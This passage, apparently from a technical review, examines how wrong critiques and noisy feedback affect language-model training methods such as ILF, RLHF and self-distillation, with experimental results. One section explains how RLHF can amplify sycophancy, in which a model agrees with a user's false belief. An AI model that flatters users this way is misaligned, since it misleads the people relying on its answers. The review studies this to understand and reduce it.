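With 20% of the labels wrong, the damage was small for all three models, which fits the idea that random mistakes partly cancel. With 40% wrong, the damage was large, even though most labels were still correct and a model that learned only the general pattern would have lost little. Random mistakes therefore don't fully cancel in practice. Llama-2's improvement at 30% is presumably due to chance, which is a reason not to read much into any single result.

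Results for other tasks were mixed, so random errors are evidently not always harmless. In translation, when 40% of the training targets were unrelated sentences, Llama-2's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. In question answering, when the same share were answers to other questions, Qwen2's score on a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 68.0 to 49.7. The training targets in ILF also differ from these, because a mistaken critique usually spoils one claim in an otherwise correct text.

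Mistakes that depend on the input tend to do more harm than random ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding by Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an early language model, coped well with randomly assigned wrong labels but did much worse with realistic ones, where an example's content influenced whether its label was wrong. Human critics' mistakes are more likely to depend on the input than to be random, because people misread confusing passages more often than clear ones.

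The number of passes over the data also matters. According to the same review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that neural networks first learn from the correct examples and only later memorise the wrong ones. Early in training, the correct examples reinforce each other because they share a pattern. Once the model fits them, they change it little, and most of the remaining error comes from the wrong examples, which the model then learns one by one in further passes. Stopping training early is therefore a common remedy. It would probably do little against a shared misconception, because that is also a pattern, and the model can learn it in the first passes along with the true ones.

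### When training strengthens a bias

A shared bias can also grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Their theorems concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference ratings rather than critiques. People choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model is

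π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) ÷ *Z*

Here π_base is the model before this training, β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the probability of endorsement by

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) ÷ *Z*

where the covariance is taken over the answers of the original model. Sycophancy grows if this covariance is positive, meaning that endorsing answers tend to have the higher reward weights, exp(β*r*). When β is small, the condition is simply that endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

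In a hypothetical case, a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. Training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of endorsement by *e*, about 2.7, which raises the endorsement rate to 54%. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. If corrections score one point higher instead, β = 1 lowers it to 14%. A gap of only 0.1 points with β = 10 has the same effect as a full point with β = 1, so a small but consistent gap can greatly change the model's behavior when β is high. Real rewards vary among endorsements and among corrections, and at high β a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the effect.

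Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. For each pairing of an endorsing answer with a correcting one, they consider the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the gap favours endorsement if and only if the average of these log-odds is positive. The average can be negative even when endorsement wins most pairings. For example, if raters prefer an endorsement 55% of the time against nine corrections but only 10% of the time against a tenth, the endorsement wins nine of the ten pairings and slightly more than half of all votes. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

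To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, a low overall error rate would have hidden the prompts on which selection increased sycophancy.

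### From ratings to critiques

ILF also picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, and the paper proves a version of the theorem for this kind of selection. ILF's selector favors refinements that follow the critique, so those that repeat a critic's false claim should tend to score higher, which satisfies the condition for amplification. However, the selector that Scheurer and colleagues used was weak, so the real effect was probably small. Without selection, supervised fine-tuning should reproduce a bias about as often as it appears in the targets, although repeated rounds could still increase it.

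It is less certain that critics share raters' biases. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophantic ratings are most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief that a sycophantic answer agrees with. A user who critiques answers to their own questions may hold the same kind of false belief, and would then mistakenly criticise the correct answer. A hired critic with no stake in the question has less reason to make this mistake.

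Requiring annotators to give reasons may also help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators justified their preferences in writing, and only 1.4% of the justifications mentioned sycophantic factors and 5.9% stylistic ones. The researchers take this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance worked. But people can be swayed by a confident tone without mentioning or even noticing it. In a critique, this bias would often show up as a missing objection, because a critic who likes an answer too much is more likely to write that nothing needs to change than to ask for more agreement.

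## What happens when wrong critiques are put into the training data on purpose?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. They trained a small model with comments from a simulated user and made 20%, 50% or 80% of those comments deliberately misleading. At 80%, the model still improved, but only about as much as it did with no user feedback, so the misleading comments removed most of the benefit of the feedback but did little further harm.

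Experiments like this are rare because developers usually try to keep wrong critiques out of the data. For *CriticGEC*, for example, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to comment on attempted corrections of Chinese grammar. They generated critiques automatically and kept each one only if a second model produced the exact reference correction after reading it. This filter left 253,223 training examples, but nobody trained a model on the rejected critiques to test their effect. Most of the other evidence comes from close substitutes, either critiques written for a different problem or critiques by models that lacked the information or ability to judge the work.

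### Misleading comments from a simulated user

Tan and colleagues study assistants that keep learning after release. A user sets a task, looks at the result once and moves on. In the experiment, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, plays the user. It uses a hidden marking scheme for each task to give a score between 0 and 1 and a written comment, which serves as the critique.

The tasks involve checking AI research papers against their code and data and writing up the findings in files such as spreadsheets. The assistant is Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. After each task, it learns as follows.

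1. The assistant tries the same task seven more times in separate copies of the original files. It does not see the user's comment.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model reads the task, the first attempt, the comment and the score. It then writes a rubric, a list of 4 to 12 criteria for a good answer.
3. The frozen copy grades each of the seven new attempts against the rubric, again without seeing the comment.
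4. Training makes the attempts with above-average grades more probable and the others less probable.

If *r*ₖ is the grade of attempt *k*, the size and direction of the last step depend on the attempt's advantage:

*A*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − mean of the seven grades) ÷ (standard deviation of the seven grades + a tiny constant)

A misleading comment can therefore affect the weights only if it leads to a rubric that ranks the seven attempts less accurately. In ILF, by contrast, a refinement that repeats a critic's false claim can become the text that the model is trained to write.

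A valid comment can greatly improve how a rubric ranks answers. In one task, the assistant had to check whether a code repository implemented a paper's model consistently. A rubric based on the task alone rewarded answers that described one assumed design, so an answer could lose marks for correctly reporting that the code differed from the paper. The rubric's ranking of the seven attempts had a correlation of −0.50 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. In the comment, the user named the components to check and asked for evidence from the paper. With a rubric that included these points, the correlation rose to 0.92.

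On a random share of tasks, the researchers instructed the simulated user to write a misleading comment. It had to be a confident paragraph of roughly 60 to 100 words telling the assistant to revise its work in a wrong direction. The errors had to conflict with the task or the evidence, not just reflect a difference of taste. Suggested errors included bad arithmetic, reversed rankings and false claims about which files exist. A misleading comment could contain some true statements but could not be mostly correct. The share of corrupted comments is therefore close to the error fraction, ε, although the simulated user may also have made unintended mistakes in the other comments.

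The numeric score stayed accurate throughout. The researchers trained the model on 320 tasks, then tested it on 200 new tasks with the true marking schemes.

| Feedback during training | Score on new tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.30 |
| No user feedback, rubrics from the task alone | 28.23 |
| Accurate scores, 80% of comments misleading | 28.95 |
| Accurate scores, no comments | 29.10 |
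| Accurate scores and normal comments (after 300 tasks) | 32.56 |

For 20% and 50% misleading comments, the paper gives only a plot and describes the decline as graceful.

Most of the improvement did not depend on user feedback. The model gained 11.3 points with normal feedback and 6.9 without any. Extra practice and a rubric drawn from the task description were enough to produce the 6.9-point gain, and misleading comments did not remove it. User feedback added the remaining 4.3 points, but the model kept only 0.7 of those when 80% of the comments it was trained on were misleading.

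Whether the misleading comments did any harm beyond wasting the user's effort is a closer question. Suppose that a misleading comment is exactly as useful as a blank one. With 80% of comments misleading, a fifth are still normal, and they should deliver about a fifth of the usual benefit of comments:

29.10 + 0.2 × (32.56 − 29.10) ≈ 29.8

The actual score was 28.95, about 0.8 points lower. That is consistent with slight harm, but it could easily be chance, since two full training runs with normal feedback and different task orders ended 0.6 points apart.

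Tan and colleagues also checked the rubrics separately, with a similar result. They took 100 tasks, each with seven finished attempts, and compared the rubrics' rankings with the true ones. The average correlation was 0.816 with normal feedback, 0.677 with none and 0.672 with misleading feedback. The rubrics placed 14.1% of attempts on the wrong side of the average with normal feedback, 20.3% with none and 21.0% with misleading feedback. Such errors would push the model in the wrong direction. The frozen copy evidently gained little from the misleading comments but was not often misled by them.

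### What the accurate score protects

The user scores only the first attempt, and the training step leaves that attempt out. The accurate score therefore does not work as an outcome check here, even though it comes from the true marking scheme. All seven grades that change the weights come from the rubric. The score can help only if the frozen copy uses it to judge the first attempt, which might expose a comment that calls good work bad.

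This help appears to be small. A model trained with accurate scores and no comments did only 0.9 points better than one trained with no feedback, and part of that difference may come from the first attempt, which the rubric writer also saw. Most of the protection must come from elsewhere, most likely from the task description and the original files, which the frozen copy reads before it writes the rubric.

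The paper gives one example where this protection worked and one where it failed. In the first, the assistant had to compare several methods in a spreadsheet, check whether a paper's claimed improvements of 7.8% or 5.0% were right, and list caveats in a second file. The misleading comment included instructions to write a report instead of the spreadsheet, replace 7.8% with an invented 12.5%, and give an invented average of 65.0. The rubric included none of this advice and still required both files and a check of the original percentages.

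In the second case, the assistant had to rank several methods, and the task defined rank 1 as the highest average. The misleading comment said that rank 1 should go to the lowest. This time, one criterion in the rubric used the reversed order, but the others were unaffected.

The reversed ranking is also the more dangerous error for this method, because a wrong comment does the most harm when it endorses an error that the model already tends to make. Suppose the first rubric had required the invented average of 65.0. The seven attempts were made without the comment, so probably none would contain that number. All seven would lose the same number of marks, the mean would fall by the same amount, and the advantages would hardly change. But the assistant might reverse the ranking by itself. If two of the seven attempts do so, the false criterion rewards those two and marks down the other five.

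The result may not hold for human critics, whose mistakes can differ from the simulated user's. The simulated user invented new errors for each task, and these conflicted with files the rubric writer could open. People's mistakes are often more plausible, and some follow a pattern. A user who always believed that rank 1 meant the lowest value would add the same false criterion to every ranking task, and the model could learn it as a rule. A mistaken user would also probably give a good answer a low score, whereas Tan and colleagues corrupted only the comments, not the scores.

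The experiment was also short, covering 320 of the 1,800 available tasks, so it would not have shown harm that builds up slowly. The researchers tested the misleading comments only with their rubric method. They compared that method with a form of self-distillation, in which the comment directly changes the token probabilities that the model learns from, but only using normal feedback. On all 1,800 tasks, self-distillation reached 26.10 and the rubric method 41.22. A misleading comment would affect the weights more directly under self-distillation, but nobody has measured its effect in this setting.

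### Critiques of the wrong problem

To test irrelevant critiques, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues showed a Llama model with eight billion parameters wrong guidance during training and left the target answers unchanged. They used three versions of the training data, all covering the same 10,000 or so problems. One contained the original critiques, in which a larger model had identified the errors in the Llama model's first answers. Another contained critiques from unrelated problems, and the third contained a fixed generic comment.

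The irrelevant critiques are a near substitute for mistaken ones. They describe errors that the model did not make, so following them would leave the real error in place. But a critique about triangles attached to a question about probability is much easier to recognise as wrong than a mistaken critique of the answer it is attached to. Every critique in this version was irrelevant, so the experiment also did not test an ε of 0.1 or 0.2.

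The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three training runs. The tests are sets of mathematics problems, and AMC23 and AIME24 come from competitions. The untrained model's score for AIME24 is missing because the researchers measured it only in a separate experiment.

| Critiques during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
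| Generic | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Irrelevant | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Untrained model | 50.6% | 22.5% | – |

The training targets were identical, so an outcome check on them would miss this kind of harm. ILF avoids the harm by removing the critique before fine-tuning.

The size of the harm is uncertain because the tests are small. On AMC23, the model trained with irrelevant critiques scored 18.3%, or about seven correct answers out of 40, compared with nine before training and about eleven with generic critiques. The scores varied little between training runs, but every run was tested on the same 40 questions, so the result could still be due to unusual questions. AIME24 has only 30 questions, and the gap there between generic and irrelevant critiques is a third of a question.

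The differences were smaller on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The model trained on irrelevant critiques scored 2.2 points lower than the one trained on relevant critiques, but only 0.7 points lower than the one trained on generic critiques, which is not much more than the variation between runs. All three trained models beat the untrained one. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the three trained models were within 0.2 points of each other, because the untrained model already solved 85.3%. The results are good evidence that relevant critiques help, but weaker evidence that irrelevant critiques are worse than generic ones.

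Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also claim that their method is robust to poor critiques, but the experiment they cite tests the effect of incorrect first answers instead. They trained five models on 25,000 examples each, varying the proportion of first answers that were correct. The average score was 38.6% when all the first answers were correct, 36.8% when all were incorrect, and 39.9% with an equal mixture. They conclude that the mixture taught the model to judge whether a critique was valid.

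A critique that approves a correct answer and one that explains the fault in an incorrect answer are both right, so mixing correct and incorrect answers does not by itself add wrong critiques. If the larger model judged every answer perfectly, ε would be zero in all five training sets. The experiment shows that a model benefits from seeing both approval and correction. A test of robustness would have to keep the answers the same and add false critiques, such as one that rejects a correct step.

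As further evidence, they gave the finished model nonsensical critiques on a few problems. It ignored them and solved the problems, while the untrained model went wrong. But the finished model had been trained on good critiques and was given the nonsensical ones only afterward. The researchers acknowledge that they leave false critiques designed to mislead for future work.

### Critics who lack the facts

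Asking a critic to judge work without the necessary information is a more natural way to get mistaken critiques than writing deliberately false comments or swapping critiques. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model as the critic.

The models act as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and makes changes such as cancelling a booking. The critic, Gemma 4 31B, decides whether each step the agent took was a mistake. If it was, the critic writes a one-sentence critique in the agent's voice, such as "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation", and the action the agent should have taken.

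Fine-tuning then uses both kinds of step. If *h* is the conversation so far and *a* the agent's action, training works as follows:

- after a step that the critic approves, the model learns to repeat *a* given *h*, with a weight of 0.1
- after a step that the critic rejects, the model sees *h*, *a* and a message that the step was a mistake, and learns to write the critique and the corrected action, with a weight of 1

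An error by the critic can therefore harm training in several ways. If the critic rejects a correct step, the model learns to explain a fault that does not exist and to take a different action. If the critic identifies a real mistake but gives the wrong remedy, the model learns that remedy. If the critic overlooks a mistake, the model learns to repeat it, though with a tenth of the weight.

In the main experiment, the critic could see the correct sequence of actions, the criteria for success and the customer's hidden instructions, none of which the agent could see. Zeng and colleagues then took this information away and had the same critic review the same conversations. It still had the company's policies, so it could notice a skipped confirmation, but it would have had more trouble telling whether the agent had chosen the right remedy. Gemma 4 31B completed only 65.1% of the test tasks when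 it worked as an agent without the answers, so as a critic it presumably misjudged a fair number of steps.

The table shows the share of new tasks that each trained agent completed. The third column is for a simpler method, in which the agent learned only the corrected actions given by a critic that had the information.

| Agent | Untrained | Corrected actions only, informed critic | Critiques and actions, uninformed critic | Critiques and actions, informed critic |
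|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

Removing the information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, but all three agents still did better than before training. Gemma 4 E4B kept about a quarter of its improvement, Gemma 4 E2B a little under half and Nemotron nearly four-fifths. The agents come from different developers and had different training, so this order is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

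The two Gemma agents learned more from an informed critic who gave no reasons than from an uninformed critic who explained every objection, but Nemotron learned more from the uninformed critic. Explanations from a critic who is sometimes wrong can evidently still be useful, though not for every model.

Better instructions did not make up for the missing facts. The critic normally received a detailed guide to the mistakes that matter in each business. When it had no information about the correct actions, agents trained on its critiques scored only about one point higher with the guide than with a bare request to say whether the step was a mistake. Teaching human critics how to write good critiques may likewise help little when their mistakes come from not knowing the answer.

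The experiment does not give a value of ε, because Zeng and colleagues did not count the uninformed critic's mistakes. It also does not isolate the effect of the critiques. The same critic decided which steps to reject and wrote the corrected actions, so the critiques, labels and corrected actions all got worse together. Even correct critiques may have become vaguer because the critic could not see what the customer wanted. The 7.5-point loss is the overall effect of using a less informed critic, and mistaken critiques account for only part of it.

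### Weaker judges

In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic instead of withholding information. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an older seven-billion-parameter model, in two simulated environments. In WebShop, the model has to find and buy a product that meets a customer's requirements, and in ALFWorld, it carries out household tasks described in text. Each environment reports whether the model succeeded.

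In one version of their method, a judge reads a full attempt and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong or right. A copy of the model then reads the diagnosis and recalculates how probable each action in the attempt was. The method uses the change in probability to decide how much each action should count. The reward for the whole attempt still decides whether its actions become more or less probable:

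size of update = reward advantage × weight from the diagnosis

The method keeps the weight positive and within narrow limits, so a false diagnosis cannot turn a reward into a penalty through this formula. The protection is incomplete because a smaller second term in the training objective pulls the model directly towards the actions the copy prefers after reading the diagnosis.

With Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, as the judge, the trained model completed 78.1% of WebShop tasks and 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks. With an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it completed 69.2% and 76.4%. Training on the reward alone gave 64.1% and 75.3%. The weak judge therefore did not hurt performance on either benchmark, but it raised completion by only 1.1 points in ALFWorld, compared with 5.1 points in WebShop.

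This pattern resembles the result for misleading comments, where a poor critic also removed most of the benefit of a good one but did little further harm. But Li and colleagues did not measure how often either judge was wrong, and they suggest a simpler reason for the gap in WebShop: the weaker judge could read only about an eighth as much text at a time, so it may have missed parts of the long web pages. That explanation works less well for ALFWorld, where the texts are short and the gap was just as large. The weaker judge probably gave worse diagnoses there, but they could have been vague rather than false.

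The choice of critic does not always matter this much. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques and refined answers from either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or S1.1-32B, a weaker open model. The average score rose from 27.8% before training to 50.4% with Claude and 49.0% with S1.1. Worse critiques or worse target answers from S1.1 could each have lowered the score, but the difference was small. A critic's general ability therefore does not reliably predict how much damage its critiques will do.

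### The experiments side by side

The results below are scores or success rates in percent. They come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | What was wrong | How much | What stayed correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Comments were deliberately misleading | 80% of comments | User's score, task description, files | 28.95, against 32.56 with normal comments and 21.30 untrained |
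| Kapusuzoglu and colleagues | Critiques came from other problems | All critiques | Questions, first answers, target answers | AMC23: 18.3, against 31.7 with relevant critiques and 22.5 untrained. MATH-500: 53.3, against 55.5 and 50.6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Critic lacked task information | Not measured | Recorded conversations, company policies | Gemma 4 E2B: 34.2, against 46.6 with an informed critic and 24.5 untrained |
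| Li and colleagues | Judge was a weaker model | Not measured | Reward for success | WebShop: 69.2, against 78.1 with a strong judge and 64.1 with no judge |

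## Why do some training methods tolerate wrong guidance that harms others?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model any errors in its training text. On-policy self-distillation uses the same text only as a hint while the model reviews an answer it wrote itself. In one recent experiment, a model trained this way was fairly insensitive to whether the hint was right. The wrong hints in that experiment were solutions, though, and there are reasons to doubt that the tolerance extends to wrong critiques.

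### How self-distillation uses a critique

"On-policy" means that the model learns from its own output. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model reads a problem, *x*, and writes an answer, *y*.
2. The same model reads the problem again with some extra text, *c*, such as a worked solution or a critique. Instead of writing a new answer, it goes through *y* and recalculates how probable each possible next token is at every position.
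3. Training moves the probabilities that the model assigns without *c* towards the ones it assigned with *c*.

Let *p*ₜ be the model's next-token probabilities at position *t* without the extra text (the student) and *q*ₜ the probabilities with it (the self-teacher). A common version of the method minimises the average over all positions of

KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ) = Σ *q*ₜ(*v*) · log(*q*ₜ(*v*) ÷ *p*ₜ(*v*))

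where the sum runs over every possible token *v*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero where the extra text changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Suppose a model is summarising the post about the boyfriend and has just written "he". Without a critique, it gives "denied" a probability of 95% and "admitted" 5%. A mistaken critique says that he admitted the visit, and with that critique the model gives "denied" 40% and "admitted" 60%. The divergence at this position is 0.6 × log(0.60/0.05) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.95), or about 1.14, and training makes "admitted" more probable. There is no revised summary to test or discard, so the only protection at this position is the model's tendency to give the critique little weight.

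In January 2026, Hübotter and colleagues introduced a version for written feedback called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It reverses the order of the two distributions, minimising KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ), so that the push on each token is

*A*ₜ(*v*) = log(*q*ₜ(*v*) ÷ *p*ₜ(*v*))

In the example, the push is about +2.5 for "admitted" and −0.9 for "denied". On recent competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning from pass-or-fail results. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are rarely wrong, so we can learn little from this result about mistaken critiques.

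One of their experiments shows what can help when the self-teacher is unreliable. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tried, made poor use of feedback, and it learned much better when the researchers combined the training signal from the feedback with one from the test results. The same combination slightly hurt the larger Qwen3-8B.

### Right and wrong solutions

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra text has to be correct. They took mathematics problems for which a larger expert model had written at least one correct and one incorrect solution. They then trained two models with four billion parameters each, one that handled problems with images and one that handled only text. Each training run used either correct or incorrect solutions, and either self-distillation with the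 solution as extra text or supervised fine-tuning on the solution itself.

The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The third column averages five vision-language tests, and the fourth covers the 3,044 problems in those tests that the expert could solve and the untrained model could not.

| Method | Expert's solutions | Vision-language tests | Problems only the expert solved | Text-only tests |
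|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Correct | +3.69 | +11.8 | +1.95 |
| Self-distillation | Incorrect | +2.98 | +11.1 | +1.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct | +2.06 | +5.3 | −5.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Incorrect | +0.93 | +2.1 | +0.56 |

Self-distillation worked about as well with wrong solutions as with right ones. The evidence that wrong solutions did more harm in fine-tuning is weaker than it looks from the averages. On the text-only tests, fine-tuning on correct solutions was much worse than fine-tuning on incorrect ones, so something other than correctness must have mattered. On the vision-language tests, the whole difference comes from WeMath, one of the five tests. Without it, fine-tuning gained an average of 1.5 points from correct solutions and 1.6 from incorrect ones. The fourth column pools problems from the same five tests, so it doesn't independently confirm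 the difference.

### Why the wrong solutions did so little harm

To find out what effect the solutions had, Radevski and colleagues took 500 training problems, each with one answer from the untrained model. They varied the solution shown and calculated the direction in which self-distillation would move the model's probabilities at each token, *q*ₜ − *p*ₜ. They then compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

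| Compared with a correct solution | Cosine, all tokens | Cosine, last 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Another correct solution | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| The same solution with a wrong final answer | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A correct solution to a different problem | 0.34 | 0.36 |

On the vision-language problems, a wrong solution pushed the model in nearly the same direction as a right one, because most of a solution is setup and working, and much of that can be correct even in a wrong solution. The directions diverged more near the end, but the final answer made up only 2.3% of the tokens. Many answers also reached the 1,024-token limit before stating a result, which further limited the harm a wrong final answer could do. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to write the expert's whole solution, including the mistaken steps and the conclusion.

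Some methods may also tolerate wrong guidance because its content hardly matters. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied distillation from a separate, stronger teacher. They called the teacher's signal noisy if it made a wrong final answer more probable or a right one less probable. In a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 30.6% of the signals from a four-billion-parameter teacher were noisy. Yet a student trained only on answers with noisy signals improved about as much as one trained only on the rest.

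The researchers then removed the teacher. Training instead applied a fixed penalty to the least probable 20% of the tokens the student had written, making them even less probable. This worked about as well as distillation on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Some of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from making a model less erratic, which doesn't require correct guidance.

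This can't explain everything in the experiment by Radevski and colleagues. Self-distillation gained 1.02 points on the vision-language tests when the extra text was the small model's own correct solutions, compared with 3.69 when it was the expert's correct solutions. The expert's reasoning evidently contributed something, even when its conclusion was wrong. In the text-only experiment, however, a solution to an unrelated problem produced a signal about half as strong as the correct solution did, and the directions of the two signals had a cosine of 0.63, so a good part of that signal came from the format of the prompt.

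### Why critiques may be different

The expert got at least one of only three attempts at each problem right, so the wrong solutions were probably near-misses that were partly sound. A mistaken critique may have no sound part. For example, "The other woman was a colleague, not an old flame" is wrong from the start, so it pushes the model only towards the false correction.

Critiques also have a more concentrated effect than solutions. Kara and Ersoy compared the two as extra text for self-distillation, using step-by-step critiques of the model's answers. With a critique in context, token probabilities dropped most just after the wrong step and rose on correct steps. A reference solution lowered them almost everywhere, even in correct answers, because it phrased the same reasoning differently. Critiques led to higher accuracy, 35.8% against 30.6%, though on only 30 test problems. A critique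 that faults a correct step would presumably have an equally concentrated effect on the wrong part of the answer.

Even an accurate critique can make a correct step less probable. Kara and Ersoy found that self-distillation tended to have this effect when the critic wrote only "This step is correct" without repeating the step. The self-teacher's context included the approval but not the wording of the step, and it assigned lower probability to what the student had written.

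Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, used a placebo to separate the effect of a critique's content from the effect of having any critique at all. They measured how a critique changed the model's token probabilities, then subtracted the change caused by the placebo, a critique of an answer to another problem. The remaining change had to come from the critique's comments on this particular answer.

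The table compares the 20 tokens after the first confirmed error in each wrong answer with similar stretches after correct sentences. It gives the differences in standard deviations for logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. Qwen3-1.7B wrote and scored the answers.

| Extra text | Size of the shift at the error | Change in the probability of what the model wrote there |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
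| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | −0.07 |

A good critique made the model react at the error and shift away from what it had written. The reference solution had neither effect, although GPT-5.2 had used that solution to write the critique. The researchers argue that finding an error requires a search, which a model performs when it writes a critique but not when it only scores tokens.

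Each critique quoted passages from the answer and explained why each was wrong. The researchers removed one part at a time and found that the quotation mainly determined where the model reacted, while the reason determined how. The −0.62 in the table shrank to −0.16 with only the quotation and to −0.47 with only the reason. A critic who quotes a correct sentence would therefore probably direct the training signal to the wrong place, and one who quotes a real error but explains it badly might direct the signal to the right place but push the model in the wrong direction. These are inferences, since the researchers did not deliberately write false critiques.

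Qwen3-1.7B was a poor critic. Only 20% of its critiques of the puzzle answers quoted something within five sentences of a confirmed error, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2. One critique listed five supposed errors and described each as correct. The weak figures in its row cover only the places where the answer was really wrong. They would miss a strong push against a correct sentence elsewhere, so they don't show that bad critiques have little effect.

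In a small training experiment, a less accurate critic lowered the test score only slightly. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles and tested it on larger ones. It scored 56.7% after training with rewards and reference solutions, 60.6% when they added critiques by GPT-5-mini, and 59.3% when the model wrote the critiques itself. But the researchers had limited the harm that a bad critique could do. They used critiques only on answers that had failed an outcome check, and only to make the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it less probable. A mistaken critique could therefore penalise a sound step, but only in a wrong answer. Every critic also had the reference solution.

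### How strongly a critique steers the teacher

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a sense of how much influence a critique can have. The study uses a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and a smaller model as the student. Teachers in this kind of training have to continue from whatever the student has written, and they often build on its errors. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started afresh, but only 29% when it continued from a point late in a wrong answer. In 35% of those late continuations, it reached the student's wrong answer.

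The teacher could still recognise many of the errors when asked to list them. When it did not have the reference answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, and the rest were invalid objections.

The researchers therefore had the teacher criticise each wrong answer, this time with the reference answer available. The student rewrote its solution from the last error onwards, and the teacher scored the new text given the critique. From three-quarters of the way through the new text, the teacher could finish correctly 67% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. Some of this improvement must come from the reference answer, which the researchers included with the critique. Still, a wrong critique could presumably do considerable damage, since a correct one steers the teacher so strongly.

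The effect on the student was smaller. The method raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 50.1% to 54.7%, and replacing the critique and reference answer with a generic comment lowered that score by only about 1.5 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the critique's content. Giving the student the reference answer without a critique lowered the score by 5.9 points, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them.

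### Criticism from real users

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to feedback closer to ordinary human criticism. They took 14,000 logged conversations between people and chatbots and rescored the chatbots' replies, using the user's next message as the extra text. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the complaint makes the surplus words less probable. The procedure doesn't check whether a complaint is justified.

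Training on these messages raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model improved on the other tests too. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts. Some of the users were surely mistaken, so the training evidently tolerated some wrong criticism, but nobody counted how much of the criticism was wrong.

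The researchers also report that the method is robust to irrelevant messages. If a user changes the subject, the new message has little bearing on the model's last reply, so the token probabilities barely change. This protection doesn't extend to a relevant but false objection, which directly calls for a different answer.

Their theoretical analysis makes idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets those responses. Under these assumptions, the method trains the model to maximise the satisfaction of the user it is talking to. If that user objects to a true statement, the method trains the model to please someone who is wrong.

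### Weighting revisions by their results

A method can also tolerate bad critiques by checking what they lead to. Song and colleagues propose two ways to learn from critiques, which they call reinforcement learning from text feedback, but only one of the two makes this check.

Their self-distillation variant differs from SDPO because the model writes a revision. For a task *x₀*, the model makes *N* first attempts, *y₀*, receives a critique of each and writes a revision, *y₁*. Training then makes revision *i* more or less probable as a first answer to the task, in proportion to

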